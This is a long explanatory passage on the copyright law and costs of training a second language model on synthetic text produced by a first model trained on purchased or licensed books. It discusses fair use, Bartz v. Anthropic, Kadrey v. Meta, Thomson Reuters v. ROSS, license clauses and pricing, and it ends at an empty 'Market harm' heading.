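# Training on purchased or licensed data to produce copyright-free outputs: the law and the costs

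## What is the route, and what does the law have to allow for it to work?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and much of the best training text, such as novels and textbooks, is under copyright. An alternative is synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), synthetic data is appealing partly because it avoids the unclear legal position of text scraped from the internet.

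One way to use synthetic data starts with a developer lawfully acquiring works, by buying copies or taking licenses, and training a first model on them. The developer uses that model to generate a large amount of new text, discards whatever fails a check for copying, and trains a second model wholly or mainly on the rest. The public uses only the second model. As a running example, suppose a developer buys 100,000 printed novels and textbooks, including a crime novel set in a lighthouse and a biology textbook with a chapter on photosynthesis.

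### Why developers consider it

Piracy liability is the most visible reason for taking this route. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books before it began buying print ones. It later settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* records that the court approved the settlement in July 2026, and cites a count of over 150 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States. But buying the books is enough to remove the piracy problem, so the extra steps of producing synthetic text need a different justification.

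Saving money may be one reason to take this route. Anthropic's book buyer sent major publishers "an email or two" about licenses, let the conversations lapse, and then spent many millions of dollars on print books, often used ones. The judge in *Bartz* noted that Anthropic could have trained without such books if it had spent more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples, and on computing. The route uses the first model instead of staff writers. A developer might also be able to pay for the source works once and reuse the synthetic text in later models, though a license could forbid that reuse.

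The other candidate is memorization. A model can store passages of its training text and reproduce them, and a second model that never saw the lighthouse novel has far less opportunity to recite it. In January 2024, in an online forum discussion of the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, a commenter proposed that a company keep an internal "dirty" model, trained on everything, and use its output to train a public "clean" model, much as engineers once cloned the IBM PC's built-in software without copying its code. The commenter expected the clean model to be unable to quote anything copyrighted or write Harry Potter fan fiction, but still able to write a coherent story about a school for young wizards. The dirty model in that proposal was trained on scraped data, so it carried all the legal risk of the scraping. Starting from purchased or licensed works changes that risk, but the clean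 model could still learn to quote copyrighted text if the dirty model's output contains memorized passages.

Critics call this laundering. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) applies the term to a developer who turns proprietary text into substitutes with the same meaning, trains on the substitutes, and can later claim never to have used the originals. Outsiders often detect unauthorized training by checking whether a model finds certain texts more predictable than comparable texts it never saw. The paper explains that this difference disappears when a model is trained on substitutes. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) makes the related legal argument that copyright liability depends on evidence of copying, which a chain of two models could destroy. Both objections apply most strongly to a developer with no right to the originals, but even an honest developer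 needs records, because it cannot clear itself just by letting people test the second model.

### The copyright rules involved

The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, two of which matter at every step here. The reproduction right covers copying all or part of a work, including inexact copies that are substantially similar to the original. The derivative-work right covers new works based on old ones, such as translations, abridgments and other adaptations. To establish infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work, according to the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

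Neither right extends to ideas. Section 102(b) of the Act, which LawShelf's *What Can be Copyrighted* quotes in full, denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) uses *Star Wars* as an example. Copyright may stop someone from selling their own version of it, but nobody owns the broader idea of a story about people fighting in space. Anyone may likewise explain how photosynthesis works or set a murder in a lighthouse, though the sentences of a particular textbook or novel belong to its copyright owner. The law is less certain about what falls between a bare premise and the exact sentences. A writer's general style is free to imitate, for instance, while a fictional character sometimes has protection of its own. The route assumes that the first model can pass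 on facts, ideas and command of the language without passing on protected expression.

An owner who claims that a particular output infringes must prove that the accused party actually copied the work and that the output is substantially similar to it. Owners often prove copying indirectly, by showing that the other side had access to the original. The Congressional Research Service suggests that training an AI on the work might show access. If a developer bought the lighthouse novel and kept the receipt, its own records are evidence of access, so the argument will be about similarity. The tests for similarity are loose. Some courts have compared the "total concept and feel" of two works, and leading cases consider both how much the copier took and how important that material was to the original.

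Copying that would otherwise infringe may still be lawful as fair use. This is a defense, so the developer bears the burden of proof. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, one with a further purpose or different character from the original's, does better.
2. The nature of the copied work. In *Bartz* this factor weighed against Anthropic, which had chosen the books for their expressive qualities.
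3. How much of the work the copier took, and how substantial that portion was.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value, which the Supreme Court has described as the most important factor.

The US Copyright Office takes the view that different uses in developing a model require separate consideration. On that view, a developer following this five-step route could win on scanning and still lose on training, or win on both and still be liable for a near copy that the first model later generates.

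### The five steps

**Acquiring the works.** A developer that buys printed books has to convert them to digital text before training a model on them. Anthropic's contractors stripped the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them into PDFs with machine-readable text, and discarded the paper. The developer in the example therefore copies the lighthouse novel before training begins, which raises the question of whether owning a book includes the right to digitize it. In *Bartz*, the court held that this scanning was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy. If a developer licenses files from a publisher instead, the contract determines what copying is allowed.

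Training the first model creates many more copies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described a working copy of each selected book, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then a "tokenized" copy. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a model processes, each with its own number. The training process then copied the tokenized version so many more times that Anthropic considered it impractical even to estimate the number.

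Most of the later legal trouble stems from how training uses those tokens. A model consists largely of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. They start out random. The US Copyright Office illustrates training with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". The training software has the model estimate how likely each possible next token is, compares the estimate with the token Jane Austen used, and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few". It does the same for every later token in the passage, and then for a vast number of other passages, some of which open with the same words and continue differently. This phase, called pre-training, makes up the bulk of training. A smaller phase, post-training, teaches the model to do things like follow instructions.

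Training is meant to make the weights capture general patterns of language, but nothing in the procedure limits them to that, and they sometimes capture a particular paragraph. This raises the legal questions of whether fair use or a license covers the copies used in training, and whether the finished model is itself a copy. The Copyright Office sees a strong argument that the model is a copy of any work whose protected expression it can produce when that expression isn't in the prompt. The Office compares the weights to a compressed image file, which still holds the picture even though nobody can read it by eye. In *Bartz*, the judge assumed for the sake of the ruling that the models contained compressed copies of the books, and still found the training to be fair use.

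The developer then uses the first model to generate synthetic text, such as an explanation of photosynthesis for fifteen-year-olds or a crime story set on an island. Legally, an output copies the source works only if it takes protected expression from them. One that closely follows a chapter of a source textbook, for example, is a new reproduction and perhaps also a derivative work.

The legal risk depends heavily on what the developer puts in the prompt. The developer can give the model only a topic, or paste in a page of the textbook and ask for a rewrite. Microsoft used the second method in building part of the training data for its model Phi-4, with existing human-written works as "seeds" for a model to rewrite or expand. The Copyright Office cites this as an example of curation that may implicate the right to make derivative works. Giving only a topic is legally safer because the source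 page is not in the prompt, but it is no guarantee, since the page may still be in the model's weights.

**Checking and pruning.** To find near copies, the developer has to compare the synthetic text with the source works, which means keeping the books in searchable form after the first model is finished. This further use of the library needs its own legal justification, and *Bartz* does not provide one. Anthropic filtered Claude's output, but neither side raised the issue of any copies of works the filters might have used, and the judge expressly excluded them from the ruling. I expect a court would view copies kept to prevent infringement favorably, but that is a guess, and the question is still open.

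According to the Copyright Office, discarding training data afterwards does not affect whether copying it infringed. By the same reasoning, if the first model writes a near copy of the lighthouse novel, pruning that copy keeps it out of the second model, but the developer would still need a defense for the original reproduction, even if no reader ever saw it.

**Training the second model.** The developer again makes working, cleaned and tokenized copies, this time of synthetic text. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a small "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to each possible answer. The newsletter essay *distilling the arguments down* describes the simpler form common today, in which the developer gives the teacher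 a prompt, saves its response, and later trains the student on that text.

Distillation can add a skill to a finished model with a small amount of synthetic text. In the essay's example, a Stanford project gave an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, strong reasoning ability by training it for 26 minutes on a Google model's worked answers to 1,000 questions. Qwen had already been through its main training, so the result does not show that a developer can build a model from nothing on synthetic text. Starting from somebody else's finished model also matters legally, because the developer takes on whatever material went into training it.

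The main legal question at this last step is whether flaws in the first model's training, or copied passages in its output, carry over to the second model. Most commercial providers' contracts also forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. These terms can apply whether or not the training infringes copyright. A developer avoids them by training its own first model instead of using a provider's.

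### Two meanings of "copyright-free"

People who call synthetic text "copyright-free" may mean that it is non-infringing, because it copies no protected expression from anyone else's work, or that it is unowned, because no human authored it and so no copyright arises in it. US courts have not recognized copyright in works without a human author, and the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that AI output qualifies for copyright only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

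Suppose the first model, asked for the opening of a crime story, writes out a page of the lighthouse novel with the detective's name changed. No person authored the change, so the developer gains no copyright in the page. But the page is a near copy of a protected novel, and the novelist can object to it. If the developer instead hires a biology teacher to write a fresh account of photosynthesis, that text infringes nothing, but either the teacher or the developer owns it, depending on their contract. The model's own fresh account of photosynthesis would be copyright-free in both senses, because no one would own it and it would infringe nothing.

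Human editing can make an unowned text partly owned, because an editor may hold copyright in what they creatively add. But under section 103 of the Copyright Act (US Code, *Subject matter of copyright*), protection does not extend to any part of a work that uses existing copyrighted material unlawfully. Someone who edits the lighthouse page therefore gets no copyright in the part that copies the novel, and the page still infringes.

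The text used to train the second model needs to be copyright-free in the sense of non-infringing. If it is also unowned, the developer needs no permission from an author of the output, but cannot assert copyright against a rival who obtains the corpus and trains on it. A record that no person wrote or edited a batch of text is strong evidence that the whole batch is unowned. Whether the batch infringes depends on what each passage contains, so the developer has to check the passages against the books.

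## What does buying or licensing a work entitle a developer to do, and at what price?

Buying a printed book gives the buyer a physical object and almost no rights in the text. Under section 202 of the Copyright Act, a sale of the object transfers none of the copyright. Section 109(a), the basis of the "first-sale doctrine", lets the owner of a lawfully made copy sell it, give it away or destroy it without permission. A developer who buys the lighthouse novel may therefore resell or destroy it, but section 109(a) does not let the developer copy it, and scanning and training both involve copying.

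First sale also means that the price of a used book goes to the bookseller, not the author. Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that it could have bought used copies without paying the authors. Once a used copy has been sold, the author can object only to the copying.

### Bought books

Anthropic began buying books in earnest after February 2024, when it hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey's team wrote to distributors and retailers about bulk orders for a "research library". According to Saueurs in *Project Panama* (2026), Anthropic bought tens of thousands of books at a time from sellers such as Better World Books and World of Books. It sought a firm that could cut up and scan 500,000 to two million books in six months, which is about 2,700 a day at the lower figure.

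The plaintiffs in *Bartz* objected to Anthropic converting these books from paper to digital, but did not claim that it had failed to pay for them. Anthropic argued that scanning was a necessary step in training, so whatever justified the training also justified the scanning. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California instead approved the scanning on a narrower ground, which would hold even if nobody ever trained a model on the scans.

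That ground was the convenience of a scan, which takes up less space than a book and is easier to search. Neither property is part of the author's creative work. Earlier courts had been sympathetic to similar copying. In *Texaco* (1992), the judge suggested that copying a purchased scientific journal article onto microfilm to save space might be transformative. In the Betamax case, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs to watch later, which left them with an extra copy. Anthropic had no extra copy because it destroyed each paper book after scanning it, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received a scan. The court contrasted this with Napster, the file-sharing service, whose users called their copying "space-shifting" while giving millions of extra copies to strangers.

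The authors also argued that they could have charged more for digital copies than for paper ones. Judge Alsup accepted this and assumed that Anthropic would have bought digital copies from them if it could not have found used print ones. He still saw no loss that the Copyright Act protects against, because copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. He found that the first and third fair use factors favored Anthropic, the fourth was neutral, and the second weighed slightly against it.

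A developer relying on this ruling has to stay close to its facts. If it scans the lighthouse novel and then sells the paper copy to recover some of the cost, the first-sale doctrine covers the resale. But two copies now exist instead of one, so the court's main reason for approving the scan no longer applies. Passing the scans to a partner company would be at least as risky. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected an online library's practice of lending scans of print books, even though the library's policy was to lend no more copies at a time than it had on the shelf.

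The ruling also doesn't cover everything a developer might do with the scans in-house. Judge Alsup refused to approve copies that Anthropic's engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because the company had supplied too little evidence about them. A developer taking this route needs the scans for one such purpose, checking synthetic text for near copies. A footnote in the order is mildly encouraging, because it gives a plagiarism checker as an example of a use that inherently requires keeping a library copy, and a near-copy check works in much the same way.

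All of this comes from one trial judge's ruling. The parties settled before an appeals court could review it, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

### Pirated books and the settlement

Judge Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against Anthropic for the pirated library copies. Anthropic argued that the downloads deserved the same protection as the training because it had intended a transformative use for the files. Alsup answered that Anthropic had kept the files as a permanent, general-purpose library, including books it had decided never to train on. Anthropic could have bought such a library, as it later did, so each pirated file replaced a sale.

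The judge went further and doubted that a developer could justify downloading a pirated book that was available to buy, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. He did not have to decide that question, so his doubt is not part of the holding.

The judge wrote that the developer's later purchase of the same titles "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", though it might reduce the statutory damages, which the Act sets per work so that an owner does not have to prove a loss. A developer that already holds pirated files therefore cannot clear them by buying print copies. It has to scan the print copies and stop using the pirated files, and it may still owe money for the original download.

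Statutory damages explain why Anthropic settled. They normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 for willful infringement. Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to avoid damages of upwards of $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Seven million pirated copies at the maximum rate come to roughly that sum. The settlement's final list had only 482,460 works, partly because a book qualified only if its owner had registered it promptly with the Copyright Office. The maximum for those works would have been about $72 billion.

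The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay comes to about $3,100 for each listed work. A second judge noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20, that this was about four times the statutory minimum. Owners had by then claimed 440,490 of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation of $3,127 per claimed work after fees and costs. The author and publisher usually split this equally if their publishing contract is still in force. The publisher Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the list. At $1,500 a title, it would receive about $21 million. Three law firms and a class member filed appeals in August. In November, the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said that the first payments were expected to go out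 that month.

The $3,000 settled owners' claims over past copying, up to August 25, 2025. It gave Anthropic no permission to use the books, so it is not the price of a license. Owners kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from that date on. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and copies made from them (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). To use one of those books for a future model, Anthropic still has to buy or license a copy.

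### E-books and databases

Digital works usually come with a contract. Under Amazon's terms, for example, Kindle books are licensed, not sold. The first-sale doctrine protects only people who own their copy, and a Kindle customer generally does not. Even for someone who owns a file, the doctrine is of limited help, because sending the file to a buyer creates a new copy. A federal appeals court relied on that point in 2018 when it ruled against ReDigi, a marketplace for second-hand music files. Many e-books also have digital locks. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act generally forbids breaking them, and fair use is not a dependable defense for doing so.

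A contract can restrict the use of material that copyright does not protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that the listings were not under copyright, but it enforced the license in the box, which allowed only non-commercial use. On that reasoning, a developer that subscribes to a database of biology journals under a contract that bars text mining could breach the contract by mining the articles, even if a court would call the mining fair use. The same applies to a clause against AI training. The database owner could also cut off the developer's access.

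The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations mine works to which they have lawful access, even if a contract forbids it. The directive does not give commercial developers the same protection against contract terms.

Paper books therefore have an advantage, since someone who buys a used textbook has not normally agreed to any terms. They may also be cheaper. The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* reports an allegation, in filings in a US copyright suit, that Apple expanded a book-scanning project after working out that buying and digitizing books cost less than licensing e-books from publishers.

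### License clauses

A developer who only buys a copy of a work depends on a court finding fair use. A license gives permission, but only for the uses its wording covers. A clause allowing a company "to train AI models" does not clearly cover using one model to write the training text for another. A publisher could argue that it set its price for one model and that the developer is using synthetic text to get the others free.

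The developer should look for at least these terms before signing:

| Clause | What the route needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Permission to copy whole works for commercial model training | The license may cover only search or display |
| Retention | Permission to keep searchable text once training ends | The developer cannot check later outputs against the sources |
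| Synthetic data | Permission to generate training text, and to put source passages in prompts if the developer plans to | A ban on training other models with the outputs closes the route |
| Later models | Permission to reuse the synthetic text in future models | The publisher may ask for a new fee each time |
| Sublicensing | Rights for contractors, cloud providers and recipients of the second model or the corpus | The developer may be unable to outsource work or release the results |
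| Deletion at expiry | A duty to delete source files only | The publisher may demand deletion of models and synthetic text |
| Warranty of title | A promise that the publisher holds the rights it is granting, with compensation if it does not | An author may sue over rights the publisher never had |

Developers can easily overlook what happens when a license expires. Suppose the developer takes a three-year license for the biology textbook, and in the first year its model writes 10,000 explanations of photosynthesis. In the fourth year the publisher invokes a clause requiring deletion of "all materials derived from the licensed works". If the explanations copy none of the textbook's expression, the publisher has no copyright claim to them, but it might have a claim under the contract. The developer could then have to delete the synthetic text and perhaps the second model. It would do better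 to agree with the publisher at the start that it can keep model weights and non-infringing outputs after the license ends.

Even then, deleting the source files would leave nothing to check new outputs against. One possible compromise is to let the developer keep fingerprints of the text, short codes computed from each passage. A matching code would flag a copied passage without the developer keeping the readable book.

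The consequences of ignoring a clause also depend on how the parties draft it. Copying that the license never permitted may be infringement and expose the developer to statutory damages. If the developer merely breaks a promise, such as to send the publisher an annual report, the publisher would normally have only a contract claim.

### Prices

Most companies do not disclose the prices of their licensing deals, so it is much easier to find out that a deal exists than what it cost. *AI Licensing* (2025), by the Copyright Alliance, a group representing rights holders, lists existing licenses and partnerships. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks agreements with news publishers, including one that ended the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*'s lawsuit against OpenAI.

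The best-known price for books dates from November 2024, when HarperCollins offered a three-year AI training license on selected nonfiction titles for $5,000 each, with half going to the author. The publisher asked each author to opt in, which adds work but reduces the risk that it sells rights an old publishing contract never gave it.

News deals tend to be lump sums. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024 it reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the *Journal*'s parent company, was worth more than $250 million over five years. Both deals cover showing news content to users as well as training on it, so dividing the total by the number of articles would not give a price for training. The deals may also be atypical. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026),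 Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, describes the News Corp deal as an exception that other publishers have mistaken for a baseline.

Images are far cheaper per item. The chief executive of Freepik, a stock-image company, told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images for two to four cents each. At that rate, a million images would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Less is known about music prices. Major record companies announced agreements with the AI music services Udio and Suno in late 2025 but didn't give prices.

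The market is also moving away from the training licences this route needs. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) features Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) covers one alternative, a pay-per-use arrangement that lets AI agents consult research papers. Paying for an agent to read a paper while answering a question does not by itself give a developer permission to train a model on it.

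### The cost of 500,000 titles

The running example has 100,000 books, but a general-purpose model may need more. In *Bartz*, the judge found that Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of books per model even if books made up a small fraction of the training text. So suppose the developer wants 500,000 titles.

The cost of buying books can only be roughly estimated, because court documents redact both the number Anthropic bought and the total cost, according to the news site Harici. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the *Washington Post*'s account that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year to buy millions of books and cut off their spines. If it spent between $20 million and $90 million on between two and nine million books, it paid about $2 to $45 per book. At those rates, 500,000 titles would cost $1.1 million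 to $22.5 million. At $15 per title, including scanning, they would cost $7.5 million.

Common paperbacks will cost less than that and specialist textbooks more. Some sellers will refuse the order. Fortune (2026) describes a bookseller named De Vries who received a bulk request but does not sell in bulk.

| Payment | Per title | 500,000 titles | What it buys | What it does not buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
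| Purchase and scanning | about $15 | $7.5 million | A paper copy, and a scan to replace it if a court follows *Bartz* | Permission to train |
| Training license at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 | $2.5 billion | Three years of permission on the agreed terms | Anything outside those terms, possibly including synthetic data |
| Settlement at the *Bartz* rate | about $3,000 | $1.5 billion | An end to claims over past copying | A usable copy, future use, or protection for outputs |

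The HarperCollins price per title is more than 300 times the cost of buying and scanning a book. That price was for selected titles, and a developer licensing half a million books would expect a discount. But even at $100 a title, the total would be $50 million, more than six times the purchase cost.

The extra money spent on a license mostly buys protection against losing a lawsuit. If a developer buys its books, loses on fair use and pays the *Bartz* rate, it owes $1.5 billion. A license at $100 a title costs $42.5 million more than purchase, or about 3% of that liability. On these numbers alone, the license is worth having if the developer thinks its chance of losing is higher than that. At $5,000 a title, the license costs more than the settlement would, so protection against a loss in court would not justify it.

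The calculation is crude because a court could award much more or less than the *Bartz* rate, and could also order the developer to stop using the model. Owners who never registered their books cannot claim statutory damages. Still, the calculation suggests that a cautious developer might pay a fair amount for permission, though far less than $5,000 per book.

### Can a small developer afford it?

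Few companies could pay $2.5 billion for books. Negotiating is expensive too, since 500,000 titles could involve thousands of publishers and many authors. In *Bartz*, Anthropic argued that these transaction costs would exceed the benefit of a deal, so developers would either stop negotiating or give up on the technology. The plaintiffs replied that a market for training licenses was already emerging. Judge Alsup thought the evidence could support either side and assumed for his ruling that the plaintiffs were right. Whether such a market should count against fair use is a separate dispute about the training itself.

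Rights holders can point to the agreements already signed and to collective licensing, where one organization grants permission on behalf of many owners. The Copyright Alliance lists collective licenses as evidence that the market is growing. Collective licensing is a good answer to the complaint about negotiating costs, because a developer could deal with one body instead of thousands, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about price. It would also help with this route only if the license allowed the developer to generate synthetic data and reuse it, and getting many different owners to accept a standard license with those terms would be difficult.

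The rights holders have a stronger case when the developer is large. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Saueurs, and it had let its talks with publishers lapse long before price became an obstacle. A company of that size can hardly claim that it has only a startup's budget to pay from.

A small developer can't afford to license hundreds of thousands of books, but it might afford a narrower set. Licensing two hundred biology textbooks at the full HarperCollins price of $5,000 each would cost $1 million. The same money would buy and scan more than 65,000 used books at $15 each. But if an author sued over training on the used books, the developer's only defense would be fair use, and it might struggle to pay lawyers to argue it.

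## Is training on lawfully obtained works fair use?

US copyright law has no rule written for AI training, so a developer sued over it usually has to argue fair use. Two federal trial judges in San Francisco accepted that defense from language model developers in June 2025. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected it for a legal search engine, but stressed that the product did not write new text. A developer that buys its books and trains a generative first model on them is closer to the San Francisco cases, but no appeals court has endorsed those rulings.

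### The three main cases

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the closest case to training on purchased or licensed data to produce copyright-free outputs. Judge Alsup approved the scanning of purchased books and ruled separately on the copies Anthropic made to train its models. Anthropic filtered Claude's output, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing passage.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. Meta won on the training claim. But Judge Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors had "made the wrong arguments". His ruling bound only the thirteen authors, because the case was not a class action.

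The third case is older and concerns a simpler kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online legal research service. Anyone may copy court opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. It had about ten million opinions to search, but it needed examples of good and bad answers to train on. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, Thomson Reuters refused, and ROSS bought training material from another company.

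That company, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. To take an invented example, a headnote stating that a shopkeeper must clear ice from the entrance would become "Must a shopkeeper clear ice from the entrance?" The passage labeled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. ROSS's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. Its users saw only passages from the opinions, not the headnotes.

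Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware, at first left fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. ROSS's own expert had said that the memo questions for 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. The judge compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying for 2,243 of those headnotes. The ABA Journal reported that Thomson Reuters had claimed 21,787 headnotes in all and that the judge left the rest for trial.

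The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

The trial judges in the three cases ruled on the four fair use factors as follows. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* reports the rulings for *ROSS*.

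| Factor | *Bartz*, training copies | *Kadrey* | *ROSS*, 2025 trial ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | For ROSS |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Meta | For ROSS |
| Market effect | For Anthropic | For Meta, on the evidence presented | For Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

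In every case, whoever won on purpose and market effect won on fair use overall.

### Purpose and character

Judge Alsup called training a model to write new text "quintessentially transformative". Anthropic used its copies of books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text so that the model could respond to new prompts, whereas people buy a novel to read it.

The authors argued that Anthropic was using their books to teach its models to write, and that they should be able to refuse. Alsup replied that authors may charge for a copy of a book but cannot charge readers again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also said that Anthropic wanted the books' creative expression as well as their facts and grammar. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had chosen the books for the quality of the writing, but he ruled against the authors because the models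 had not passed any particular work's creative elements on to the public.

Their remaining argument was that the law should not let computers do everything it lets people do, and they cited the 2025 *ROSS* ruling. Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished *ROSS* as a case about a search tool that competed with another search tool. He instead compared Claude to a legal AI that writes new text, and cited *White v. West* (2014), a New York decision finding fair use, as a case on similar facts. That comparison is loose, since *White* concerned companies that had put lawyers' briefs into searchable databases. Judge Chhabria agreed with Alsup on the first factor, finding Meta's use highly transformative, but he rejected the analogy with human learning.

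ROSS could make a similar argument, because it had used the headnotes only inside the company to train software. The Third Circuit considered the purpose of the training. ROSS wanted a product that would find the law in response to a question, and headnotes also help people find the law. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative at best". Users never saw the headnotes, but that did not make the use fair, because training was an intermediate step toward a competing commercial service. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, ROSS's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user.

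The law professor Matthew Sag had criticized this reasoning in the trial court's ruling. Earlier courts had allowed companies to copy whole works internally to run a plagiarism checker or a book search engine. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found little explanation of why ROSS's internal copying was different, except that it helped build a rival research tool. That is a real difference, though, because Google's book search did not replace the books it indexed, while ROSS hoped lawyers would use its product instead of Westlaw.

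The synthetic-data route adds an intermediate step, which is training a first model to write training text for the second. The *Bartz* order offers some guidance on how a court might treat that step. Judge Alsup wrote that each use of a copy needs its own justification, and he rejected Anthropic's suggestion that an exciting end product excuses every "back-end step, invisible to the public". He also noted that, under an earlier appeals court ruling, intermediate copying can infringe even if the final product does not. A developer may therefore need to defend both the first model's training and what the second model does.

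### The nature of the works and the amount copied

Fair use is harder to establish for fiction than for factual works, so on this factor the lighthouse novel is a riskier source than the biology textbook. The difference seldom decides a case. Judge Alsup weighed this factor against Anthropic for both novels and nonfiction because both contained original expression.

The *ROSS* appeal shows how little creativity a text needs for copyright protection. Westlaw tells its editors to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language. ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be original. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the editors had to decide which point each headnote would cover, which facts to include, and how to state the point concisely.

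Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want wide access to their work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a phrase if there are very few ways to express the underlying idea, because protecting the phrase would give its author control of the idea. The doctrine could plausibly apply to a one-sentence rule of law or a textbook's definition of photosynthesis. After *ROSS*, a developer in the Third Circuit should hesitate to assume that short factual statements may be copied word for word.

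The amount copied does not necessarily count against the developer, even though training uses entire books. Courts judge the amount against the purpose of the copying, and they give more weight to how much of the work the public receives than to how much the developer copied. Both the *Bartz* order and the *ROSS* trial ruling applied that test in the developer's favor.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had a better argument, that Anthropic did not need their books to train its model. Judge Alsup accepted this but held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary. Since a model needs billions of words, he reasoned, using any one book was about as reasonable as using the next. An author might make this argument more forcefully against a developer that already owns a large synthetic corpus but trains another model directly on books, because that developer has an alternative.

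Copying even a tiny share of the owner's material can also be enough to lose a case. According to Sterne Kessler, the headnotes at issue in *ROSS* were 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million. The 2,243 headnotes on which ROSS lost were about 0.008%.

### Market harm

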